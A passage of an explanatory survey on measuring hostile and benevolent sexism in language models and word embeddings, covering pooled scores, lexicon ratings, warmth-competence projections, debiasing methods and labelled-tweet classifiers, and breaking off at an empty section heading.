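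*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019) made a similar separation. It drew on an experiment by Heilman and colleagues (2004), who found that people saw women as less likable than men when the women had clearly succeeded in a typically male job, and as less competent when their success was uncertain. The paper tests each penalty separately, using likability words with sentences saying that a named person "is an engineer with superior technical skills" and competence words with sentences saying only that the person "is an engineer". After a correction for the number of tests, only competence showed a significant bias, and only in control sentences that did not mention engineering. This is weak evidence for the double penalty, but a combined test could not have shown which penalty was missing.

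### Pooling the two forms

A researcher who measures both forms of sexism can still lose the distinction by averaging the two scores. The ASI page that EMERGE publishes at UC San Diego lists the average as an option, alongside the two separate scores. The systems in this table are invented.

| Invented system | Hostile score | Benevolent score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
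| System B | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| System C before training | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| System C after training | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

Systems A and B get the same gender-bias score, although A's bias is mostly hostile and B's is mostly benevolent, or patronising. A company choosing an assistant to screen job applicants would want to know which kind of bias each system has, because people's hostile sexism scores predict rejecting a woman for a management job and their benevolent sexism scores do not.

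System C's overall sexism score fell by half, but all of the improvement came from the hostile score, so a woman who asks it for career advice might get the same overprotective answer as before. The lower score also may not mean that the system is half as sexist. Van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) point out in *Undesirable Biases in NLP* that a score twice as high need not mean that a model is twice as biased, since a test's scale may not match the thing it measures.

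Changing the weights only changes which systems tie. If benevolent sexism counts double, a system with a hostile score of 4 and a benevolent score of 1 ties with one that scores 2 on both. A pooled score also gives developers a reason to work on whichever form is easier to reduce. In people, that may be hostile sexism, according to Bareket and Fiske, although few researchers have tested ways to reduce either form.

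### Scores that respond only to hostility

Some scores miss benevolent sexism entirely. Toxicity classifiers, for example, rate patronising compliments as harmless. A classifier might score an insult to women at 0.8 and the sentence "Women need a good man to look after them" at 0.02, the same as a remark about the weather (these figures are invented).

A sentiment score runs from negative to positive, so a warm sentence can raise it, but a researcher who treats negative text about women as evidence of bias will count that sentence as unbiased or as biased in women's favour. Stańczak and Augenstein write that sentiment is "indicative solely of hostile biases", which is a judgment about what sentiment means rather than an experimental result.

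The claim is slightly too strong. The survey mentions Voigt and colleagues (2018), who found that online replies to women were more positive than replies to men, and it suggests benevolent sexism as a possible reason. Unusually positive text about women can therefore be a clue to benevolent sexism. But a sentiment score cannot distinguish benevolent sexism from politeness or from the women-are-wonderful effect, which *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) examines in AI systems.

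Stańczak and Augenstein recommend adding word ratings for dominance and arousal (how active a word sounds) because stereotypes often present women as weak and passive. In a hypothetical example, readers rate a benevolent description at +0.6 for valence (sentiment) and −0.5 for dominance, and a respectful one at +0.6 and +0.3. The descriptions differ only in dominance, so sentiment alone would not distinguish them.

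Dominance ratings also have gaps. They cover only the words on a list and treat each word as having the same meaning everywhere, and the lists in the survey are all in English. Hostile sexism complicates the ratings because it often portrays women as domineering or manipulative, and such words may score high on dominance. The ratings also don't show what a text is about. Hoyle and colleagues (2019), whose work the survey describes, found that positive adjectives for women in books referred to the body more often than positive adjectives for men did.

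### Scores that detect both forms but cannot tell them apart

A gender-bias score can ignore tone. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) measured how far words that should be neutral lean towards either gender, whether or not the words are pleasant.

They began by finding a gender direction in an embedding. Subtracting the numbers for "he" from those for "she" gives a direction that runs from male to female, but a single pair is unreliable, since "man" is also a verb and an exclamation. They therefore took the differences for ten pairs, including "woman" and "man" and "daughter" and "son", and used principal component analysis to find the one direction that accounts for most of the variation among them. With g for this direction and N for a list of words that should be neutral, the score is

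Direct Bias = mean of |cos(w, g)|ᶜ over every word w in N

The vertical bars remove the sign, so leanings towards "he" and "she" both count. The number c sets how strict the measure is. When c is 1, a word counts in proportion to its lean, and when c is 0, any lean counts in full. For 327 occupations in an embedding of Google News articles, Direct Bias with c = 1 was 0.08.

Citing Glick and Fiske, the 2016 paper also describes benevolent sexism as attributing positive traits such as helpfulness to women. It argues that linking women with a flattering word such as "attractive" can lead to discrimination if it weakens their link with a word such as "professional". A measure limited to negative words would miss the link with "attractive", which Direct Bias can detect. However, the Direct Bias formula treats each word separately, so it cannot show whether a stronger link with "attractive" has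 weakened the link with "professional".

Direct Bias cannot identify the form of sexism either. If "pure" and "delicate" each have a cosine of 0.3 with the female end of the gender direction in one embedding, and "manipulative" and "shrill" do in another, both embeddings get a Direct Bias of 0.3. A third embedding, in which "boss" and "warrior" lean just as far towards the male end, gets the same score. The difference may not matter to someone who wants to remove every gender association, but someone who wants to know whether the system will insult women or patronise them has to look at the words themselves.

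A score can detect both forms only if it uses the right direction. Schröder and colleagues give a counterexample with "he" at (−1, 2), "she" at (1, −2), "man" at (−1, −2) and "woman" at (1, 2). The female words are on the right and the male words are on the left, but principal component analysis selects the vertical direction because the points are more spread out vertically than horizontally. A neutral word at (1, 0) is closer to both female words than to either male word, yet its Direct Bias is 0.

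### Could one score still be enough?

The best objection to the claim that a single score can miss one form of sexism is that hostile and benevolent sexism are correlated in people, as *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) points out. A good score for hostile sexism might therefore stand in for both with less testing.

How well a hostile sexism score predicts a benevolent one depends on how strongly the two are correlated. Among individual Americans the correlation is typically .45, so knowing a person's hostile score reduces the typical error in guessing their benevolent score by only about a tenth. For national averages among men the correlation is .89, which reduces the error by more than half. A hostile score alone might therefore be enough for a rough comparison of models trained on text from different countries and not adjusted afterwards.

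In people, the correlation between hostile and benevolent sexism describes how the two attitudes occur together when nobody is trying to change just one of them. Most chat assistants are different because their developers train them to avoid hostile language. Suppose four models score 1, 2, 3 and 4 on both forms, so that the hostile score perfectly predicts the benevolent one. If training then lowers every hostile score to 0 and leaves the benevolent scores unchanged, all four models have the same hostile score, but their benevolent scores still range from 1 to 4.

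van der Wal and colleagues describe a similar limit with a school example. Asking children to calculate 8!, 9! and 10! (8! is 8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1) separates the best at arithmetic from the merely very good, but everyone else gets zero. A test of crude insults has the reverse problem. It can separate hostile models from polite ones but has nothing to offer once all of them are polite.

Some evidence suggests that training moves models away from human patterns of answering. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 18 models with people on questions from sources such as the World Values Survey. The models gave more benign and socially desirable answers than people did, though the average shift was moderate. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, strengthened this tendency in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The study uses "benevolence"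 to mean kindly answers in general, not benevolent sexism, so it does not show that training weakens the correlation between hostile and benevolent sexism. But the result does make it risky to assume that a correlation found in people still holds in models after training.

Training could also lower hostile and benevolent sexism together, especially if the raters or the written rules discourage stereotypes about women's roles as well as insults. One score might then be enough. But to know this, a developer would have to measure both forms before and after training, and repeat the check whenever the training changed.

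### What a better measure must show

Splitting a score in two helps only if the new scores measure the right things. Van der Wal and colleagues borrow tests for this from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures qualities nobody can observe directly. They distinguish a construct, such as intelligence or a model's gender bias, from its operationalization, the imperfect procedure used to measure it, such as an IQ test or WEAT. Validity is the extent to which differences in scores reflect differences in the construct.

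Content validity requires a measure to cover every important part of the construct and leave out what does not belong. A measure of sexism therefore needs enough material on both hostile and benevolent beliefs, and no items that only measure friendliness or a liking for romance. If researchers still want a combined score, van der Wal and colleagues suggest checking whether it predicts harm better than its parts do. They also recommend factor analysis, which Glick and Fiske used on the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, to test whether the items fall into the expected groups. This is harder with AI systems because hundreds of different language models are far harder to find than hundreds of people.

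A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same thing and predicts the outcomes it should. A hostile sexism score should predict insults and unfair rejections, and a benevolent sexism score should predict overprotective advice or praise that leaves out a woman's ability. Existing bias measures often lack convergent validity. Several research teams have found that measures meant to capture the same bias do not correlate with each other.

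Divergent validity means that a score does not just track something else. A benevolent sexism score that rises whenever a model is polite would lack it, and comparing the model's answers about women with its answers about men would reveal this. Low general ability can also distort a score, because a small model that does not understand the questions may answer at random and so appear unbiased. Researchers must also account for method effects, in which two scores agree because they come from the same kind of test. For example, if a model agrees with nearly every statement on a questionnaire, its hostile and benevolent scores will both be high, whatever it writes elsewhere.

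van der Wal and colleagues mention a more direct check, which is to build a model that is deliberately more biased and see whether its score goes up. With two forms of sexism, a researcher could train one copy of a model on hostile text and another on benevolent text. Each score should rise mainly in the matching copy. If both rise equally in both copies, the measure has two names for one quantity.

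Scores must also be reliable, meaning reasonably free of random error. Two wordings of the same instruction should give similar results, but language models' answers often change with the wording. If rephrasing an instruction moves a benevolent-sexism score by a full point, a half-point difference between two systems is weak evidence that they differ.

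## Measures built on word embeddings and word lists

Researchers who look for benevolent sexism in word embeddings usually need a second scale, because valence alone often shows nothing. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) compared male and female names with long lists of positive and negative words and found no clear difference between the sexes. The embedding could have been unbiased, or opposite biases could have cancelled out. The second scale is usually dominance or competence, since benevolently sexist text can be expected to describe women in words that are pleasant but imply little power or ability.

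Most of this research dates from before 2025 and uses static embeddings, in which each word has one fixed list of numbers. Language models have since replaced static embeddings in most uses. They compute a new list each time a word appears, based on the sentence around it, so "fair" gets different numbers in "fair hair" and "fair trial". The older studies still matter because researchers have applied their word lists and calculations to the newer models.

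### Valence and dominance

Researchers measure valence and dominance by looking words up in a lexicon, a list of words with ratings from human readers. Stańczak and Augenstein list two lexicons that cover both qualities, one with about 20,000 English words and one with 13,915. In the larger one, the NRC VAD Lexicon, ratings run from 0 to 1. "Loved" and "kill" are near opposite ends of its valence scale (1.0 and .052) but have similar dominance ratings (.673 and .736).

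Marjanovic, Stańczak and Augenstein (2021), in *Quantifying gender biases towards politicians on Reddit*, applied this lexicon to Reddit comments. They wanted to detect benevolent sexism as well as hostility, and based on earlier studies, they expected benevolent sexism to appear as positive sentiment combined with low dominance. They collected about 10 million comments from July 2018 to December 2019 and used software to identify which politician each one discussed. For the 8.2 million comments that each discussed only one politician, they averaged the ratings of every word that appeared in the lexicon.

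| Average rating | Comments about men | Comments about women | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | .325 | .314 | 0.05 |
| Dominance | .300 | .285 | 0.08 |

Cohen's d is an effect size much like WEAT's, and researchers usually treat values below 0.2 as negligible. Both differences are statistically significant, but with 8.2 million comments almost any difference would be. The valence difference is also the opposite of what benevolent sexism would produce, since comments about women were slightly less pleasant. A sentiment classifier gave much the same result. Marjanovic and colleagues concluded that the tone of the comments showed neither hostile nor benevolent sexism.

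Their method could easily have missed both. It averages all the rated words in a comment, including those about policies, opponents and other commenters. If someone writes that a senator is too delicate to fight corruption, "fight" and "corruption" count as much as "delicate". Hostile comments about some women could also offset benevolent comments about others. The software identified the right woman in only half of the cases the researchers checked by hand, so they estimate that they captured 31% of the political conversation about women in these communities.

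Other measures in the same study found large differences. Commenters called women by their first names in 25% of mentions and men in 2%. They used only the surname for 70% of mentions of men but 22% of mentions of women. The researchers also looked for descriptive words that commenters applied disproportionately to one sex, using a version of pointwise mutual information, a standard measure of how often two things occur together compared with chance:

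PMIe(w, g) = ln[ e(w, g) ÷ (e(w) × e(g) ÷ E) ]

Here e(w, g) is the number of politicians of gender g whom commenters described with the word w, e(w) is the number of politicians of any gender they described with it, e(g) is the number of politicians of gender g, and E is the total number of politicians. Suppose 200 of 1,000 politicians are women and commenters call 50 politicians "elegant". We would expect 10 of the 50 to be women by chance. If 30 are, the score is ln 3, or about 1.1. Counting politicians instead of mentions stops one famous person from distorting the results. When the researchers counted mentions, "Cherokee" and "Somalian" were among the words most associated with women, because of Elizabeth Warren and Ilhan Omar.

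Among the 100 words that leaned most towards women, 19 concerned the body, seven clothing and six family. Among the 100 that leaned most towards men, three concerned the body and none clothing or family. Twenty of the male words concerned a profession or political beliefs, compared with seven of the female words. Existing lexicons covered only about a third of these words, so two volunteers labelled them by hand. Hoyle and colleagues had found in 2019 that writers of books often praised women's bodies, but the body words on Reddit were mostly negative or neutral. Commenters evidently treated female politicians differently in ways that ratings of pleasantness and power did not show.

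*Gender Bias in Word Embeddings* (Caliskan et al., 2022) found something closer to the expected pattern in static embeddings trained on internet text. Words closer to women in the embeddings were higher in valence, while those closer to men were higher in dominance and arousal. Widespread benevolent sexism would produce this pattern, though the women-are-wonderful effect could account for the difference in valence.

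Word frequency could also account for part of such a pattern. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023) found that in GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, roughly the 3,000 most common words tended to lean male and rarer words female. The researchers called the result startling because meaning should matter far more than frequency. If writers use powerful words more often than submissive ones, powerful words will lean male partly for that reason.

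Researchers can also measure dominance but lose that information when they combine it with other ratings. *Looking for a Handsome Carpenter! Debiasing GPT-3 Job Advertisements* (2022) used the NRC lexicon to score advertisements written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. One of its measures was the share of words rated above .75 for valence, arousal or dominance. "Loved" counts because it is pleasant, and it counts as much as a word with a dominance of .9. An advertisement full of warm words could therefore get the same score as one full of powerful words.

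### Word associations and women's position

If low-dominance associations matter, they should correlate with worse outcomes for women. *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* (Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues, 2026) compares such associations with outcomes across places. The paper first appeared at a workshop in 2019 and uses tweets from 2018. The researchers trained a separate embedding on English-language tweets from each of 99 countries and 51 US regions (the states and Washington, D.C.). In each embedding, they drew a line from the average of the male words to the average of the female words and measured how far themed word lists leaned towards the female end.

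They then calculated R², the share of variation in a statistic that the lean accounts for. Women had more political power relative to men where government words leaned more female (R² = .28). Women did worse on an index of economic participation where words such as "humanity" and "welfare" leaned more female (R² = .33). Across the US regions, women earned less relative to men where words like "dangerous" and "toxic" leaned more female (R² = .51). Lists of random words never accounted for more than 9% of the variation in any statistic.

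Of all the single words, "pretty" had the strongest link to countries' overall gender gaps (R² = .19), which were larger where the word was more closely associated with women. This fits the idea that a compliment can accompany inequality. But Friedman and colleagues had many words to choose from, and national wealth or religion could influence both how people tweet and how women fare. People who tweet in English are also an unusual group in many of the countries.

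For each US statistic, the researchers also took the adjectives whose lean was related to it and looked up their valence and dominance ratings in the smaller lexicon. The adjectives that leaned female where the pay gap was small were rated both more pleasant and more powerful than those that leaned female where it was large. The same was true for women's share of the workforce, of state legislators and of mathematics and computing degrees. Ambivalent sexism theory predicts more specifically that pleasant but weak words will lean female where women are worse off. To test this, the researchers would have had to examine those words separately.

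The problem is that pleasant words are often also powerful words. *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings* (Charlesworth, Ghate and colleagues, 2024) sorted 100 traits by whether each lay closer to words for men or women, and for rich or poor people, in a GloVe embedding. It also did this for race. The table gives the share of traits in each group that were positive, warm, competent and dominant.

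| Group | Positive | Warm | Competent | Dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich women | 78% | 83% | 78% | 74% |
| Rich men | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Poor women | 18% | 18% | 23% | 18% |
| Poor men | 28% | 28% | 28% | 28% |

Charlesworth and colleagues call this a halo effect, in which a group that seems good in one way seems good in every way. Class mattered much more than gender. For rich women, warmth was 9 points higher than dominance, which slightly fits the benevolent pattern, but with about 25 traits in each group, the difference is only two traits. When four scores move together like this, the second scale adds little information to the first.

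### Warmth and competence

Competence is the other common choice for a second scale, and it has the advantage of a psychological theory behind it, the stereotype content model. Fraser, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2021), in *Understanding and Countering Stereotypes*, turned the model into a procedure for static embeddings. They started from lists of English words that psychologists had already linked to each quality:

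| | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | friendly, warm, trustworthy, sincere (74 words in all) | cold, repellent, dishonest, selfish (81 words) |
| Competence | confident, assertive, smart, able (68 words) | fearful, lazy, stupid, incapable (60 words) |

Averaging the embeddings in each cell gives four points. The line from the cold point to the warm point is the warmth direction, and the line from the incompetent point to the competent point is the competence direction. If x is the embedding of some other word, its two scores are the numbers w and c that bring

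w × (warmth direction) + c × (competence direction)

as close as possible to x. A word with a positive w and a negative c is warm but incompetent.

To check the procedure, Fraser and colleagues scored 3,159 words that were not on the lists and that other researchers had labelled as high or low in warmth or competence. With the best embedding, the sign of the score matched the label for 85.0% of warmth words and 85.8% of competence words. These figures are less impressive given that about 70% of the warmth words in the full set of labels are negative, so a program that always answered "cold" would get most of them right. With GloVe embeddings trained on Twitter, accuracy was 72% to 75%.

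The researchers also tested whether the scores matched psychologists' survey findings about real groups. For each of 24 groups, they averaged the embeddings of words that crowd-workers had supplied as stereotypes and scored the result. Two-thirds of the groups scored as the surveys had predicted. Schoolgirls scored as warm but incompetent, and as warmer than schoolboys. Among the words supplied for "mommy", "caring" scored as the warmest and "childish" as the least competent.

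To detect benevolent stereotyping in a set of texts with this procedure, a researcher would collect the words that writers use to describe women and men, score each word, and compare the average scores for the two sexes. The scores below are invented.

| Word | Used to describe | Warmth | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| caring | women | +0.8 | 0 |
| gentle | women | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| naive | women | +0.3 | −0.7 |
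| **Average** | **women** | **+0.6** | **−0.3** |
| reliable | men | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| ambitious | men | −0.1 | +0.6 |
| blunt | men | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| **Average** | **men** | **0** | **+0.4** |

Women score 0.6 higher than men on warmth and 0.7 lower on competence, which is the benevolent pattern. If the researcher averaged the two scales, women would score 0.15 and men 0.2, and the difference would almost disappear. Hostile sexism should show up mainly as low warmth, because the hostile items in the ASI describe women as manipulative and quick to take offence more than as stupid.

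### Why warm but incompetent is only a proxy

The benevolent half of the ASI covers protection, women's special virtues and romance. Of these, only the special virtues are close to warmth. The item "Women should be cherished and protected by men" is about what men owe women, and the belief that every man needs a woman he adores is about neither her friendliness nor her ability. A writer could express both beliefs at length without changing the average competence score of the words used for women.

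Even the beliefs about special virtues only partly fit the pattern of higher warmth and lower competence. These lists include morality in warmth, so the claim that women have a finer moral sense raises women's warmth but does not lower their competence. The ASI counts this claim as benevolent sexism, but a researcher who requires both changes would not.

The pattern can also appear where there is no sexism. Survey respondents rate children and elderly people as warm and incompetent, as they do traditional women, so a collection of texts with many schoolgirls and few schoolboys would make female characters look warm and incompetent because of their age. Embeddings also reflect who holds which jobs. If newspapers accurately report that most chief executives are men, words for leadership will be associated with men. When Charlesworth and colleagues looked only at occupations whose workforce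 was clearly lopsided, the embedding matched 69% of them to the right combination of gender and race.

Embeddings also cannot distinguish a description from a demand. "Women are gentle", "women should be gentle" and "people expect women to be gentle, and they are tired of it" all place "women" and "gentle" close together. The distinction matters because benevolent sexism, unlike the women-are-wonderful effect, includes a view of how women should live.

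The measure is still useful, because finding that a system consistently describes women as kinder and less able than men is a good reason to read the text it produces. But nobody appears to have tested whether people with high benevolent scores on the ASI write text with this pattern, so it is unknown whether the measure captures benevolent sexism.

### The same scales in language models

Schuster, Dinisor and colleagues (2024), in *Profiling Bias in LLMs*, moved the warmth and competence scales from static embeddings to the internal representations of 12 language models. Because a word's internal representation changes with the sentence, the researchers had a model write five gender-neutral example sentences for each word on the lists and averaged the word's representations across them. They placed 100 common American women's names and 100 men's names in neutral sentences such as "This is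 Mary" and scored the names in the same way.

Women's names scored higher than men's on warmth in all 12 models, and men's names scored higher on competence in 10. The competence difference was not significant in OLMo, and in GPT-Neo women's names scored higher on both warmth and competence. GPT-Neo's result means little, however, because most of the test words for competence fell on the wrong side in that model. The researchers standardised the scores, so a lower competence score for women's names is relative to men's names and does not place women below a neutral point.

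The evidence was weaker when Schuster and colleagues used words such as "woman" and "he" instead of names. In all four Llama 3 models, the female words were significantly warmer, but the difference in competence was not significant in all of them. With only nine words for each sex, the test could easily have missed a real difference. But names also suggest a person's age, class and ethnicity, and some of the competence difference found with names might come from those.

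These were mostly small models, the largest with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and far more capable ones have since replaced them. The method also requires access to a model's internal numbers, which companies that sell access to their models usually keep private. The scores measure a model's representations, not its answers, and Schuster and colleagues say such scores are no substitute for testing a model on the task it will perform. Most recent work on chat assistants therefore examines what they write and decide.

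### Removing bias along warmth and competence

If stereotypes lie along two directions, developers might reduce them by removing those directions. Omrani, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Social-Group-Agnostic Word Embedding Debiasing via the Stereotype Content Model*, proposed this as an alternative to removing a separate direction for gender, race and every other category. They took 15 pairs of opposites for each scale, such as "genuine" and "fake" for warmth and "able" and "unable" for competence, and found the main directions with principal component analysis. The simplest way to remove a direction v (of length 1) from a word w is

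w′ = w − ⟨w, v⟩v

where ⟨w, v⟩ measures how far w extends along v. After the subtraction, the word has no component left in that direction. A gentler version, partial projection, removes less from words whose meaning depends on the direction.

To see whether bias had fallen, Omrani and colleagues ranked professions by their similarity to male words and again by their similarity to female words, then correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical. For gender, the correlation was .83 in the untreated embedding. Simple subtraction along warmth and competence left it unchanged, while partial projection along the same dimensions raised it to .97, almost as high as the .99 from partial projection along a gender direction.

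A second test, based on analogies, gave a less favourable result. The share of unbiased answers fell from .075 before treatment to .049 after partial projection along warmth and competence, although the researchers warn against giving much weight to small differences on this test. The treatment also reduced the embedding's accuracy on a standard set of analogies from .39 to .29.

Subtracting warmth and competence from every word also makes every word score zero on those directions, so those scales can no longer show whether any benevolent sexism remains. Gonen and Goldberg found in 2019 that earlier methods of this kind mostly hid gender bias rather than removing it, because words that had leaned towards the same sex still clustered together afterwards. Beliefs about protection and romance might survive in the same way.

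Ungless, Rafferty and colleagues (2022), in *A Robust Bias Mitigation Procedure Based on the Stereotype Content Model*, adapted the idea to Google's 2018 language model BERT. They trained the model further, penalising names that leaned towards either end of the warmth or competence scale. Before this training, white Americans' names were closer than Black Americans' names to the warm end (effect size 0.77) and the competent end (0.67). Afterwards, neither difference was significant. The model did about as well as before on most of five standard language tasks.

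Ungless and colleagues assumed that the less favoured group would always be seen as colder and less competent. They admit that this is too simple for women, whom people do not usually see as cold. They compared white men with Mexican American women rather than testing gender alone, and before training the men's names were associated with both more warmth and more competence. This pattern is closer to contempt than to benevolence, and a team that expects it for women in general would be looking for the wrong thing.

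*Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings* (Kocadag, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, January 2026), the most recent evaluation of these methods, extended the method to combinations of gender and race. The researchers made about 1,600 combined identities by adding or joining the embeddings of two words, then removed warmth and competence from them in three static embeddings. The coherence score for these identities was about .998 or higher for every pairing of method and embedding, compared with .86 to .98 for gender alone.

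This score and the one Omrani and colleagues used are both called the Embedding Coherence Test, but they measure different things. Omrani and colleagues compared the rankings for two social groups, so a high score meant less bias. Kocadag and colleagues compared each ranking before and after treatment, so a score close to 1 means that the groups closest to "friendly" or "intelligent" at the start were still closest at the end. Such a score suggests that the treatment preserved the embedding, but it is not evidence that the stereotypes have gone, and could even mean that they are intact. Kocadag and colleagues did not test the treated embeddings in any application, and they recommend combining the method with fairness checks on the actual task.

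### Combining associations with toxicity

Another approach adds toxicity to gender associations. Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil (2024), in *A Holistic Indicator of Polarization to Measure Online Sexism*, wanted a single number that would show how sexist an online community is. They trained a separate embedding on the comments of each community and gave every adjective three scores:

- **Gender lean (B)** is the adjective's cosine similarity to the average of eight female words ("female", "woman", "girl", "femininity", "feminine", "mom", "mother" and "daughter") minus its similarity to the average of eight matching male words.
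- **Frequency rank (F)** is the share of the community's adjectives that are less common than this one.
- **Toxicity (T)** is the share of sentences containing the adjective that a classifier labels toxic.

The indicator for women is the average of B × F × T over all adjectives that lean female. The toxicity score depends on how a community uses a word. "Casual" is harmless in most places but scores high in a forum where men use it in demeaning remarks about sex. The researchers also ran a version with pronouns in place of the eight words, to separate hostility toward women in general from attacks on particular women.

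To test the indicator, Ghafouri and colleagues mixed neutral comments with a growing proportion of comments that people had labelled misogynistic. The indicator's correlation with that proportion was above .97 (the paper's abstract gives .93). Among real communities, the indicator was highest for forums that earlier researchers had described as misogynistic. It was also high for IncelTear, whose members quote misogynistic posts to mock them, so a high value does not always mean that members agree with what they write.

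The indicator measures hostile sexism but almost completely misses benevolent sexism. Suppose that in some forum "manipulative" has a lean of 0.2, a frequency rank of 0.9 and a toxicity of 0.5, which multiply to 0.09. "Delicate" might lean further towards women, at 0.3, with a frequency rank of 0.8, but if only 2% of the sentences containing it are toxic, it scores 0.005. The average of the two is about 0.05, roughly half the score for "manipulative" alone, so adding patronising compliments can make a forum appear less sexist.

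Hostile sexism is easier to measure from words than benevolent sexism. *Divided by discipline?* (2024), a review of research on measuring online sexism, cites earlier work in which detection was easier on collections with a lot of hostile sexism, because certain words indicate it whatever the context. Benevolent sexism has fewer such words. Words it often uses, such as "protect", "pure" and "adore", are also common in text unrelated to women's place in society.

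Ghafouri and colleagues point out that researchers could replace toxicity with another quality, such as sarcasm. Replacing it with benevolent sexism would give a community two scores, one for each form. But this would require a classifier that recognises benevolent sexism, and researchers would first need sentences labelled by people to build one.

No published embedding test appears to give validated, separate scores for hostile and benevolent sexism. Word lists for each form would be easy to make, with "manipulative" and "ungrateful" for hostile sexism and "cherish" and "pure" for benevolent sexism, but an embedding does not record who cherishes whom. *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (2026) does score the two forms separately, but by annotating whole speeches as hostile, benevolent, both or neither.

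## Text labelled as hostile or benevolent

A sentence can show who is supposed to protect whom, which a word embedding cannot. To detect hostile and benevolent sexism, researchers train classifiers on text that people have labelled. A classifier turns each example into numbers, such as word counts, and adjusts the weight of each number until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. The researchers then test it on labelled examples that were not used in training. They usually give the classifier no definition of benevolent sexism, only texts that people put in that class, so it can label texts correctly by using patterns that have nothing to do with sexism.

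Three measures describe how well a classifier does. For the benevolent class, they are:

precision = texts correctly classified as benevolent ÷ all texts the classifier called benevolent

recall = texts correctly classified as benevolent ÷ all texts that people called benevolent

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose people labelled 100 tweets benevolent, and a classifier labels 80 tweets benevolent, 60 of them correctly. Its precision is .75, its recall is .60 and its F1 is .67.

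### Tweets gathered by phrase

Jha and Mamidi (2017), in *When does a Compliment become Sexist?*, built what they believed was the first dataset to separate hostile from benevolent sexism. They searched Twitter for phrases they considered typical of benevolent sexism, such as "smart for a girl", "like a man" and "love of a woman", and for hashtags such as #womensday. They went through the 95,292 resulting tweets by hand and kept any that expressed protective paternalism, complementary gender differentiation or heterosexual intimacy, the three benevolent components of ambivalent sexism theory. That left 7,205 tweets, but most were retweets and only 712 were unique.

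Jha and Mamidi took their hostile tweets from a hate-speech dataset that Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy published in 2016. The dataset's sexist tweets became the hostile class (2,254 unique tweets), and its tweets that were neither sexist nor racist became a class called "others" (7,129). Jha and Mamidi trained three classifiers, including a support vector machine that used the words in each tweet but not their order, and a neural network that processed the words in sequence.

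| Classifier | Class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Benevolent | .97 | .69 | .80 |
| Support vector machine | Hostile | .89 | .33 | .48 |
| Neural network | Benevolent | .69 | .77 | .73 |
| Neural network | Hostile | .57 | .65 | .61 |

FastText, a program from Facebook that uses words and short phrases, performed best of the three. It scored .87 overall across the three classes. For comparison, a program that labelled every tweet "others" would be right 71% of the time.

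Both classifiers in the table did better on benevolent sexism than on hostile sexism, which is suspicious because people find benevolent sexism harder to recognise. This is probably because of how Jha and Mamidi collected the tweets. Every benevolent tweet came from a search for a few phrases, and "think like man" and "act like man" were among the most common three-word sequences in that class once small words were removed. Many hostile tweets came from viewers of the Australian television show *My Kitchen Rules*, and their most common words included its hashtag, #mkr, and the name Kat. A classifier could separate the two classes well by learning that "like a man" means benevolent and "#mkr" means hostile. It would then be unable to recognise "Women should be cherished and protected by men", which contains neither.

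Testing on unseen tweets does not reveal this problem, because the test tweets came from the same searches. Jha and Mamidi acknowledge that their search terms biased the collection and probably missed many forms of benevolent sexism. Some of the terms also fit benevolent sexism poorly. "Smart for a girl" sounds like a compliment, but it implies that girls are usually not smart, which is closer to the hostile belief that women are less competent than to the belief that they have special virtues.

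### Testing whether classifiers learned the concept

Samory, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Call me sexist, but*, gathered sexist statements without relying on search terms. They collected 764 items from about 30 psychological questionnaires, including the ASI. Of these, 536 expressed sexist views and 228 egalitarian ones. A simple classifier trained on the original labels of the Twitter data that Jha and Mamidi had used scored an F1 of only .42 on the questionnaire items. Some of this failure is because academics write more formally than people on Twitter. But even classifiers trained on some of the questionnaire items reached only .72 on the rest, so the items are hard to classify in themselves.

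Samory and colleagues tested a crude rule that labelled a tweet sexist if it contained any gendered word, such as "mother" or "waitress". Although the rule does not measure sexism, it scored .73 on the original labels, which suggests that gendered words alone could predict many of the labels in the Twitter data.

The researchers also asked crowdworkers to make sexist messages non-sexist with as few changes as possible. For example, a worker could turn "women are usually not as smart as men" into "women are usually not as tall as men". The two sentences share nearly all their words, so a classifier that relies on words like "women" and "men" will label both the same way. A simple classifier trained on unedited tweets scored about .90 on other unedited tweets, but below .70 when edited messages replaced the ordinary non-sexist ones.

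Adding edited messages to the training data made the classifiers more robust. The best one, a version of BERT trained on all the sources together, scored .63 on the questionnaire items, compared with .60 without the edited messages. These classifiers only separated sexist from non-sexist text. The study did not test whether a classifier could tell a hostile questionnaire item from a benevolent one, though the ASI has both kinds.

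Samory and colleagues also had crowdworkers relabel 678 of the benevolent tweets, with five workers for each tweet. A majority of the five found sexism in only 183 tweets (27%), compared with 41% of a sample of the hostile tweets. The researchers concluded that most of the tweets had been wrongly selected. Some clearly had been, such as a "benevolent" tweet that mocked #adaywithoutwomen as the invention of an insecure feminist.

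But the new labels may have missed some benevolent sexism. The instructions listed four kinds of sexist content: expectations about how women should behave, stereotypes and comparisons, endorsing inequality, and denying inequality or rejecting feminism. A tweet saying that a man is nothing without a woman's love fits none of these well. The same crowdworkers' labels matched those of the questionnaires on 743 of the 764 items, and most of the 21 mismatches involved benevolent sexism or sexism against men.

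### A taxonomy without a benevolent class

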